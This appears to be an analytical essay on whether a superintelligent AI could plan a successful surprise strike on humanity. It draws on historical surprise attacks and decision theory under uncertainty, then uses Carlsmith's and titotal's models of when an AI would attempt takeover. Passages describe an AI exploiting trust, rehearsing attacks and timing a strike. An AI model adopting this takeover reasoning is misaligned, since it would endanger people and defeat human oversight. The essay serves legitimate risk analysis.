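*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that AI might make the ocean "transparent", so that submarines could no longer hide, locate every mobile launcher, or enable a missile defence good enough to stop any missiles that survived a first strike. It presents these as possibilities and doesn't estimate how likely they are. The forum post *AI and ISR* (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance) explains how AI could help find these weapons. Sensors already produce far more data than people can search before a launcher moves, and machine learning is unusually good at picking out a faint signal from noise.

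That seems right, provided a sensor has recorded the signal. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) describes a commercial group of 21 satellites that photographs a given place about six times a day. Between two pictures, a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could go 160 kilometres. The company plans up to 30 pictures a day, which would cut the distance to about 32 kilometres. Extra intelligence could help guess where the truck went, but more frequent pictures would help more, and those require launching more satellites.

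Fetter and Sankaran also expect new technology to help the side that is hiding, partly because it could offer better ways to deceive an opponent. Large groups of small satellites could also replace the few big ones that now carry warnings and orders. This would make it much harder to cut a country off from its own weapons.

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues left the question open but added that fear of a successful first strike could be dangerous even if unjustified, because it might make governments quicker to fire in a crisis. A country could also enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had disabled its forces. These works give a reason to think that the difficulty of finding every submarine and launcher at once could change, and a superintelligence might change it faster than governments could respond. None of them shows that AI could find them all.

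### Why surprise usually works at first

Planned nuclear first strikes were never carried out, but many conventional surprise attacks were. In his 1982 book *Surprise Attack*, the political scientist Richard Betts studied the major cases since the late 1930s. He found that attackers nearly always achieve surprise, usually even though the victim had warnings. Leaders doubt the warnings, wait for clearer ones, or worry that mobilising will provoke the war they hope to avoid. Earlier false alarms strengthen all of these tendencies.

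This pattern suggests that an attacker doesn't need perfect secrecy. A superintelligence preparing a strike might leave many clues and still surprise people. But surprise doesn't reliably win wars. Germany in 1941 and North Korea in 1950 both surprised their enemies but didn't win the wars they had started.

Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941 fits the pattern closely. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto wanted to cripple the American Pacific Fleet for about six months while Japan seized South-East Asia and its oil. Six aircraft carriers sent about 350 aircraft in two waves, which gave the attackers a large local advantage. They sank or damaged all eight battleships in the harbour and lost only 29 aircraft, a better result than they had expected from their war games. More than an hour before the attack, an American destroyer had sunk a small Japanese submarine outside the harbour. A radar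 crew also detected the first wave, but an officer mistook it for American bombers due from California.

The US Pacific Fleet's three aircraft carriers were away from Pearl Harbor when Japan attacked. The Japanese commanders had learned this the night before but attacked anyway, since they couldn't wait near Hawaii until the carriers came back. Their aircraft left the fuel tanks and repair yards largely intact, and six of the eight battleships eventually returned to service. Six months later, at the Battle of Midway, American carrier aircraft sank four of the six carriers that had launched the attack.

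Japan's most serious mistake was misjudging how Americans would react to the attack on Pearl Harbor. Its leaders hoped the United States would accept a negotiated peace rather than fight a long war across the Pacific, but Congress declared war the next day with only one vote against. Better bombing wouldn't have corrected that mistake, and the attack's success probably strengthened the American reaction.

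Israel's air strike of 5 June 1967 is the best example for the other side. After weeks of crisis, Israel sent nearly all of its roughly 200 combat aircraft against Egypt's airfields and kept only 12 back for defence. Its planners correctly predicted that they could destroy the Egyptian air force on the ground. By evening Israel had destroyed about 300 Egyptian aircraft and much of the Jordanian and Syrian air forces, and had lost 19 aircraft of its own.

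The Israeli plan had a margin for error and a way to correct mistakes. Pilots had practised it for years, and ground crews could send a returning aircraft out again within minutes, so the Israelis could strike again at any airfield that still worked. Aircraft couldn't take off from a bombed runway to retaliate in the meantime, which made repeat strikes much safer than they would be against nuclear missiles.

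Israel was also lucky. A Jordanian radar station saw the aircraft and sent a warning, but the Egyptians had just changed their codes and couldn't read it. Egyptian gunners had orders to hold their fire because their own commander was in the air. The planners hadn't counted on either accident, and the strike might well have succeeded without them.

Israel won the war in six days, but the victory didn't settle the conflict. Egypt rebuilt its air force with Soviet help, and in October 1973 Egypt and Syria launched their own surprise attack on Israel. Israeli intelligence had detailed indications that an attack was coming, but Wirtz says that few other intelligence organisations have made so little use of so much information.

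### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel's attack on Iran on 13 June 2025 came closer to the modern idea of a strike, because it aimed at leaders and scientists as well as weapons. Israel had already damaged Iran's air defences in October 2024. More than 200 aircraft took part in the attack, and agents inside Iran launched drones they had smuggled in. Within hours, Israel had killed the head of the armed forces, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards and several nuclear scientists.

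Israel expected retaliation, and it came that evening. Iran quickly replaced the dead commanders, though Israel killed one of the replacements four days later. Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles over 12 days, most of which Israeli and American defences stopped. Israel's air superiority was so great that it lost no crewed aircraft. But it relied on American bombers to attack the most deeply buried nuclear site, and after the ceasefire, international inspectors couldn't verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The strike was meant to stop a nuclear programme, so that uranium was equivalent to missile silos surviving a nuclear first strike.

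The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Iran named his son Mojtaba as his successor less than two weeks later. Meanwhile, Iranian forces fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states, and most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz stopped. A ceasefire came only in April. Although the attackers had far better weapons and intelligence, killing Khamenei didn't disable Iran.

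A strike with a smaller aim can do better. In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid that lasted a few hours. His vice-president took over and largely cooperated with Washington. The raid had to reach only one man and could leave the rest of the Venezuelan state in place. A strike on humanity that left governments standing and tried to make them obey would depend on how particular people reacted, as the bombing of Rotterdam did.

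### The strikes that people forget

Like the Spanish conquests, these cases aren't a random sample. The Israeli success of 1967 is much better known than the attempts to copy it. Pakistan attacked Indian airfields on 3 December 1971 but did little lasting damage, and India won the war in less than two weeks. Iraq attacked Iranian airfields on 22 September 1980, but most of Iran's aircraft were in hardened shelters. Iran sent well over a hundred aircraft against Iraq the next day, and the war lasted eight years.

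Attacks that planners called off are even easier to miss. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, as Lieber and Press recount in their reply to critics, President Kennedy asked his military chiefs whether the United States could still disarm the Soviet Union without suffering retaliation. By September 1963 a briefing had shown him that it couldn't. Because Kennedy never launched such an attack, it isn't on any list of failed surprise attacks. If planners usually abandon the plans that look weak, the attacks that take place will succeed more often than the average plan would have.

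Selection can also hide successes, because a threat so overwhelming that the victim gives in at once never becomes a famous battle. The record therefore can't provide a success rate for strikes in general, let alone for one by a superintelligence. It is more useful for showing what tends to go wrong. Attackers have been much better at predicting the first day than what people would do afterwards.

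### How far the comparison goes

A superintelligence would face the same problem as a nuclear planner, that one mistaken assumption can make many parts of a plan fail together. It could test the parts of its plan but not the whole, and thousands of separate actions might test the assumption behind them only once. If it tried to disarm every state, it would also face the same kinds of submarines and missiles as the nuclear planner, but in nine countries rather than one.

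But the attackers and victims in these cases were about equally intelligent. A much better planner might have avoided some of the mistakes. Several Japanese officers, including Yamamoto, doubted that Japan could win a long war against the United States, so avoiding that error did not require superhuman insight. The American carriers, however, were away from the harbour, and no amount of thought could have changed that.

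Retaliation might also work differently against an AI. Forty surviving missiles deter a country because its cities are fixed targets. A government that survived an AI's attack might not know who had attacked it or where the AI's computers were, and it might fire at another country by mistake. The AI could then tolerate more surviving missiles than a nuclear state could, unless the retaliation hit the chips and power stations the AI needed.

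Wirtz's dilemma is also weaker for an AI. A government usually wants to strike during a crisis, when its opponent is watching. An AI that people trusted could have reason to strike even when there was no crisis, and could choose a day when nobody was on alert. It might even be helping to run the warning systems.

The nuclear case may also make a strike look harder than it would be elsewhere. Governments have spent decades and enormous sums on silos, submarines and warning satellites because they feared a first strike. They have made no comparable effort to help hospitals, power grids or food supplies survive an attack by a more intelligent adversary. An attacker that could win without disarming the nuclear forces would face much less preparation.

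## Can an attacker know in advance that its plan is robust?

Choosing the range of conditions in which a plan has to work is itself a prediction. If a planner concludes that a plan will work whatever the defenders do, that conclusion covers only the responses the planner has thought of.

Let $U$ be the set of conditions that the planner allows for, and suppose that the plan works in all of them. Then

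$$P(\text{win}) \geq P(\text{the real conditions lie in } U).$$

The planner doesn't have to know which of these conditions will hold, so it has less to predict. But to be 99% sure of winning on this basis, it has to be 99% sure that the actual conditions will fall within $U$. That is sometimes easy to know, but it can be the hardest part of the problem.

### Testing a plan against many futures

In the spring of 1982, as a British task force sailed to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged the combat modellers there to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, explaining that their simulations gave insight rather than predictions.

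RAND researchers later developed robust decision making, a method that uses models in roughly this way. Lempert (2025) writes in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that its purpose is "not to make better predictions, but to yield better decisions". Analysts model a proposed plan under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions, look for what the failures have in common, change the plan and try again.

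One of two cases described in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) is the 2007 debate in the US Congress over whether to renew a programme that backed private insurance against terrorism. Whether the programme would save taxpayers money depended partly on what share of uninsured owners' losses future Congresses would cover after a large attack. Nobody could predict that, so the analysts tried every share from 0 to 100%. The programme saved money over most of that range. Two government agencies had reached the opposite conclusion by assuming that Congress would pay uninsured owners nothing.

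The coarse prediction was safe here because a share of losses must be between 0 and 100%. An attacker could also make some safe predictions, such as that people will need air and water and that a missile silo won't move. But the agencies were wrong because they treated Congress's behaviour as fixed, much as Lieber and Press modelled Russia's submarines as staying in port.

The other case was a water agency in Southern California with a plan running to 2030. Analysts tested the plan in 200 possible futures, and it cost at least 20% too much in about 120 of them. Costs were high when at least 10% less rain fell, at least 3% less of that rain soaked into the ground, and climate change affected imported water more than expected, all together. The agency could then set aside the other uncertainties. When the analysts revised the plan so that the agency would check its supplies every five years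 and respond to any large shortfall, the number of expensive futures fell to about 30. A few more improvements reduced it to 25, and the agency chose that version.

An attacker could study its own plan in the same way. If the plan failed only when three things went wrong together, the attacker would only need to predict that they wouldn't all happen. However, most of the water agency's improvement came from checking and correcting its plan every five years, which a sudden strike would mostly rule out. The agency could also tolerate 25 bad futures, since a bad future meant a large bill. Nobody knew how likely each future was, so 25 bad futures out of 200 doesn't mean a 12.5% chance of failure.

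The list of uncertain quantities also gets long, and the insurance model had 17. Suppose an attacker's plan depends on 17 quantities and the attacker is 95% sure of its range for each. If its errors are independent, the chance that all 17 ranges are right is only 42%. To be 95% sure of all 17, it would have to be 99.7% sure of each one.

People are bad at setting such ranges. In one experiment, the decision theorists Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answers to factual questions. More than 40% of the answers fell outside those ranges. A superintelligence would presumably do far better on questions like those, where it can check its record and adjust, but it would have no record for strikes on humanity.

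### How wrong can the estimate be?

Info-gap theory is an attempt to plan without a fixed range. The Israeli engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed it for decisions with no known worst case, as i2Insights' *Managing innovation dilemmas* (2019) explains. Technion's *What is Info-Gap Theory?* defines an info-gap as the difference between what is known and what a planner needs to know to decide reliably.

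The planner starts with a best estimate and decides which outcome it can't do without. It then works out how wrong the estimate could be before the plan stopped delivering that outcome. If $u$ is the true value of some quantity and $\tilde u$ is the estimate, the robustness of a plan $q$ is

$$\hat\alpha(q) = \max\{\alpha : q \text{ succeeds whenever } |u-\tilde u| \leq \alpha\}.$$

The planner picks the plan with the largest $\hat\alpha$, even if another plan would do better when the estimate is exactly right.

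Suppose you are packing for a trip and the forecast is 10°C. Your coat is comfortable from 0 to 20 degrees, so the forecast can be wrong by 10 degrees either way. A set of thin layers is comfortable from 4 to 40 degrees, so the forecast can be wrong by only 6 degrees before you could be too cold. Under info-gap theory, the coat is the better choice. But if you looked up the wrong city, the forecast is of very little use, and you might prefer the layers because they cover 36 degrees instead of 20.

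The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich has been making this objection since a report he wrote in 2006 (Sniedovich, 2022). *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (Sniedovich, 2011) illustrates it with a rectangle containing everything that could happen. Inside is a region where the plan works, and info-gap robustness is the radius of the largest circle around the estimate that stays within that region. What happens outside that circle doesn't affect the result. *Fooled by Local Robustness* (Sniedovich, 2012) therefore calls the method "utterly unsuitable" when the estimate is poor and the range of possibilities is vast.

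Sniedovich also disputes that the theory is new. *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* argues that it is a simple case of an old rule, Wald's maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Ben-Haim's supporters can answer that maximin, unlike their theory, needs a known worst case. But the difference seems small, because a planner using info-gap theory still considers the worst case within each circle.

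Sniedovich is right that a wide margin around a bad guess proves little, but his objection doesn't apply if the margin covers everything plausible. If the coat were comfortable from −60 to 60 degrees, you wouldn't care which city the forecast was for. This is what defenders of the strike scenario mean by an overwhelming margin. An attacker might have a margin that wide for the physical effects of a weapon, but it would be much harder to get one for how governments respond to an attack unlike any in history, where even the starting estimate would be a guess.

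### Built for the wrong shocks

A planner can also make a plan more fragile by improving it. In 1999 the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle described this effect, which they called highly optimised tolerance. In one of their models, trees grow on a grid and sparks land more often in some places than others. A designer places firebreaks to save as much timber as possible. The best design puts most of its firebreaks where sparks are common. It loses very little timber to ordinary fires, but a spark in an unusual place can burn a very large area.

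A simplified version shows the tradeoff. A forester has a fixed length of firebreak to divide between two districts, and the area a fire burns is inversely proportional to the length of firebreak in its district. If she divides it evenly, each fire burns 200 hectares. But 99% of fires start in the first district, so she can reduce the average area burned by putting about ten times as much firebreak there as in the second. The shares that minimize this average are proportional to the square roots of the probabilities that a fire starts in each district. The table shows the results.

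| | Even division | Best division for the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A fire in the first district | 200 hectares | 110 hectares |
| A fire in the second district | 200 hectares | 1,095 hectares |
| Average, if 99% start in the first | 200 hectares | 120 hectares |
| Average, if half start in each | 200 hectares | About 600 hectares |

The optimised forest is 40% better if the forecast is right, but three times worse if fires are equally common in both districts.

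An attacker with limited resources faces the same choice, and would naturally put its extra attempts and best tools where it expected the most resistance. A more intelligent attacker could fit its plan more closely to its forecast, which would make the plan better on average but more likely to fail if the forecast were wrong. Greater intelligence could therefore produce a more fragile plan, unless the attacker deliberately left a margin for error.

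Having more resources also helps. With ten times as much firebreak, divided in the same way, a fire in the second district burns about 110 hectares, which is still less than under the original even division. So an attacker with enough to spare can be wrong about where the trouble will come from. Spare resources matter for the victims too. Factories and hospitals that keep only a few days' supplies cope well with late deliveries, but they could be in serious trouble if deliveries stopped everywhere at once.

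### Projects that get one try

Yudkowsky's 2026 essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence) collects cases of careful people failing at something they could attempt only once. The essay develops his argument about the "first critical try", and its reasoning is also relevant to an attacker.

Engineers built NASA's Viking 1 lander to accept new software by radio, so that they could fix mistakes after it reached Mars. In 1982 they sent an update to help its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact, so the engineers could not send a correction.

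NASA's Mars Observer spacecraft went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that fuel vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the physics and could test parts in vacuum chambers, but no test on Earth reproduced 11 months of weightlessness.

Yudkowsky's third example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929. French commanders left the Ardennes forest lightly defended because they calculated that a German army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to cross it, which would give them time to bring up troops. They ignored war games that suggested otherwise. In May 1940 the Germans came through the Ardennes, and France fell within six weeks.

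Yudkowsky argues that France had only one try at the war, despite its many earlier battles. A project can fail permanently even if people recover from many mistakes along the way. He adds that safe tests differ from the real thing partly because they are safe, so lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether you can trust them with a billion.

Commenters who work on AI safety replied that how much one learns from earlier trials is a matter of degree, and that historical analogies can't settle how much that is. One of them, Sam Marks, expects work with weaker AIs to substantially change the overall chance of catastrophe. The reply seems fair, because Yudkowsky's cases show that preparation can fall short but not how often it does.

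Most of this also applies to an attacker. It could test its persuasion on thousands of people, but none of them would know they were under attack. It could plan to correct errors during the strike, but the first surprise might cut the links it needed to do so, as happened with Viking 1.

However, Germany also had only one try in 1940, and it won. The argument can't show that both sides will fail, since a contest of this kind has a winner. The German plan wasn't robust, either. Several senior German generals thought it reckless, and its vehicles were stuck for days in a traffic jam some 250 kilometres long. French pilots saw the columns, but their commanders didn't take the reports seriously enough to respond in time. The plan won partly because the French were slower than the Germans could safely have assumed. An attacker can therefore win without a robust plan.

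Yudkowsky also explains that good engineers sometimes succeed at such projects because they turn down nearly everything and attempt only what is extremely easy for them. By the same rule, a careful superintelligence would refuse a strike that looked merely feasible, and would go ahead only if defeating humanity were as routine for it as building a bridge is for us. Yudkowsky thinks it would be that routine, but his critics disagree, and the history of space probes doesn't show who is right.

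### What rehearsal can do

The best reply on the attacker's behalf is that first attempts sometimes work. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the moon landing as an example in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. He argues that people usually succeed on a first attempt by practising in situations that are less dangerous but similar enough to learn from.

Apollo 11 shows how well practice can work. Two months earlier, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar module to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface. Less than two weeks before the Apollo 11 launch, a simulated landing exposed a mistake that nobody was looking for, when flight controllers saw an unfamiliar computer alarm and wrongly called the landing off. They then worked out which alarms they could safely ignore. When a similar alarm sounded during the real descent, they knew within seconds that the astronauts could carry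 on.

A superintelligence could rehearse far more than NASA did. It could run copies of the software its targets use and build a detailed model of each part of the plan. It could ask copies of itself to find ways to defeat the plan, although they might share its blind spots. It could also study real blackouts, epidemics and computer failures to learn how people behave in emergencies, without any risk of exposure. And it would be much more competent than today's AI companies, which Yudkowsky compares to medieval alchemists who follow recipes without understanding their materials. A superintelligence would probably understand human machines at least as well as NASA understood its spacecraft.

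That could greatly narrow the gap for the physical parts of a plan. But even perfectly realistic rehearsals leave some uncertainty about the failure rate. After 100 successes in a row, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, because a plan that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 100. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 rehearsals, all successful.

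Unlike the Moon, governments would also change their behaviour in response to an attack. And NASA could recover from failures along the way. After a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts in 1967, the agency redesigned the spacecraft. An attacker whose rehearsal went badly wrong might alert its targets.

Like past attackers, a superintelligence could probably be much surer of its first moves than of what the survivors would do next. The question is then whether it would attack despite that uncertainty.

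### When an AI can't be sure of winning

Carlsmith took this up in a 2024 essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. He compares the AI's best plan for taking over with its best peaceful alternative, and lists five things that matter to the choice:

- how satisfied the AI would be with the peaceful alternative;
- how much it wants what it would have after a successful takeover;
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing;
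- how likely it thinks it is to succeed;
- how much it dislikes the results of failing.

A 2025 essay by Carlsmith applies nearly the same list to an employee who could steal $10 million from her company by hacking its payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it. If she succeeds, she will have to live abroad under another name. Whether she tries depends on how much she likes her job, how much she wants the money on those terms, how she feels about stealing, and how much she fears prison.

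Buterin's argument about deterrence compared only the AI's chance of success with the value of its present position. Carlsmith's list adds the cost of the acts along the way and allows some failures to be worse than others. Let $B$ be the value to the AI of its best peaceful option, $G$ the value of having taken over, $I$ the cost to it of doing things it dislikes on the way, and $F$ the value of trying and failing. If it weighs these by their probabilities, it attacks only if its estimated chance of success $p$ satisfies

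$$p > \frac{B-F}{G-I-F}.$$

Bostrom imagined an AI that has to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world to check that it has. Suppose this AI is 99.9% sure that the paperclip exists, and would lose it if a takeover failed. Then $B$ is 0.999, $G$ is 1, and $I$ and $F$ are zero, so the AI should attack only if its chance of winning is above 99.9%. Carlsmith points out that the story makes sense only if the AI would give up almost nothing by trying to take over.

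He thinks the classic case for AI risk, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky make it, relies heavily on a premise of this kind, namely that some AIs could take over very easily, with a very high chance of success and by a wide variety of methods. Such an AI can ignore what happens if it fails, because success is nearly certain, and it has enough methods to avoid whatever it dislikes doing. If its training has made it unwilling to lie, for example, it can take over without doing anything it counts as lying. Even a slight preference for having taken over is then enough to motivate it to try.

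If that premise is weaker, the details of what the AI wants start to matter. Suppose the AI values a successful takeover at 1, the peaceful option at 0.5 and failure at 0, but its only route to takeover involves acts it dislikes enough to lower the value of success to 0.7. It would then need about a 71% chance of success to attempt a takeover, compared with 50% without those dislikes. Training that makes an AI averse to lying or hurting people, even imprecisely, could therefore make a difference, though an AI with a thousand easy routes might find one that avoids the acts it dislikes.

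Doubt about whether a plan is robust lowers the AI's estimate of $p$, so it could deter an attack in the same way as Buterin's defences. But Carlsmith assumes that the AI judges its chances reasonably well.

Commenters on his essay disagreed mostly about $B$. One argued that attacking could be a bad choice even for an AI that could win easily, since it could get most of what it wanted by working, trading and owning property within the law. Another guessed that an AI whose goals barely overlapped with ours would value any peaceful arrangement at close to zero, which would leave it with as little to lose as an AI that expects its makers to replace it.

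Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence could take over by itself if AI progress became extremely fast. But he expects it to arrive in a world that slightly weaker AIs have already changed, where rivals elsewhere are close behind. People could use those other AIs to guard against it, as Lee suggests, but they might join the attack or seek power separately at about the same time. An attacker in such a world would have to predict how the other AIs would respond when they saw it act.

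### Waiting or striking early

Other AIs also limit how long an attacker can prepare. The blogger titotal argues that an AI that waits for a safer margin risks losing to a rival with different goals. The rival might come from another company or be the next version of the same AI, with slightly different goals.

In titotal's model, an AI's chance of defeating humanity grows each year, but so does the number of AIs that would fight over the world afterwards. With $N$ equally matched AIs, its chance of ending up in control is its chance of defeating humanity divided by $N$. Suppose it starts alone with a 1% chance that doubles every year, while the number of AIs grows by half each year. After about 6.6 years, it would be certain to defeat humanity, but there would be nearly 15 AIs, including itself, so its chance of ending up in control would be about 7%. That is still better than the 1% chance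 it would have if it attacked at once, so it waits.

But if it had a riskier plan that would be ready after three years with a 50% chance against humanity, its overall chance would be about 15%. It would do better to attack at that point than to spend another three and a half years on a plan that couldn't fail. If the number of rivals doubled every year while its chance against humanity grew by only half, waiting would always lower its overall chance, so its best option would be to attack immediately with a 1% chance.

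The model may overstate how much an attacker loses by waiting. It treats all AIs as enemies of one another, and titotal thinks alliances between them would be unstable because each member would gain by betraying the others first. Yudkowsky, in the essay on one-shot projects, expects superintelligences to be good enough at bargaining to divide the gains fairly among themselves. If he is right, a new rival would take part of the attacker's gains but might improve the attacker's odds of success. An attacker could also sabotage competing projects, or there might be only a few because such systems are so expensive to build.

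Still, an attacker in a hurry would have less time to test its assumptions, collect evidence and build up slack. titotal infers that if takeover takes years of preparation, people would probably see weaker AIs try and fail first, and could strengthen their defences. This would not be reassuring if there were very many attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success and people learned nothing from the failures, 69 attempts would make at least one success more likely than not.
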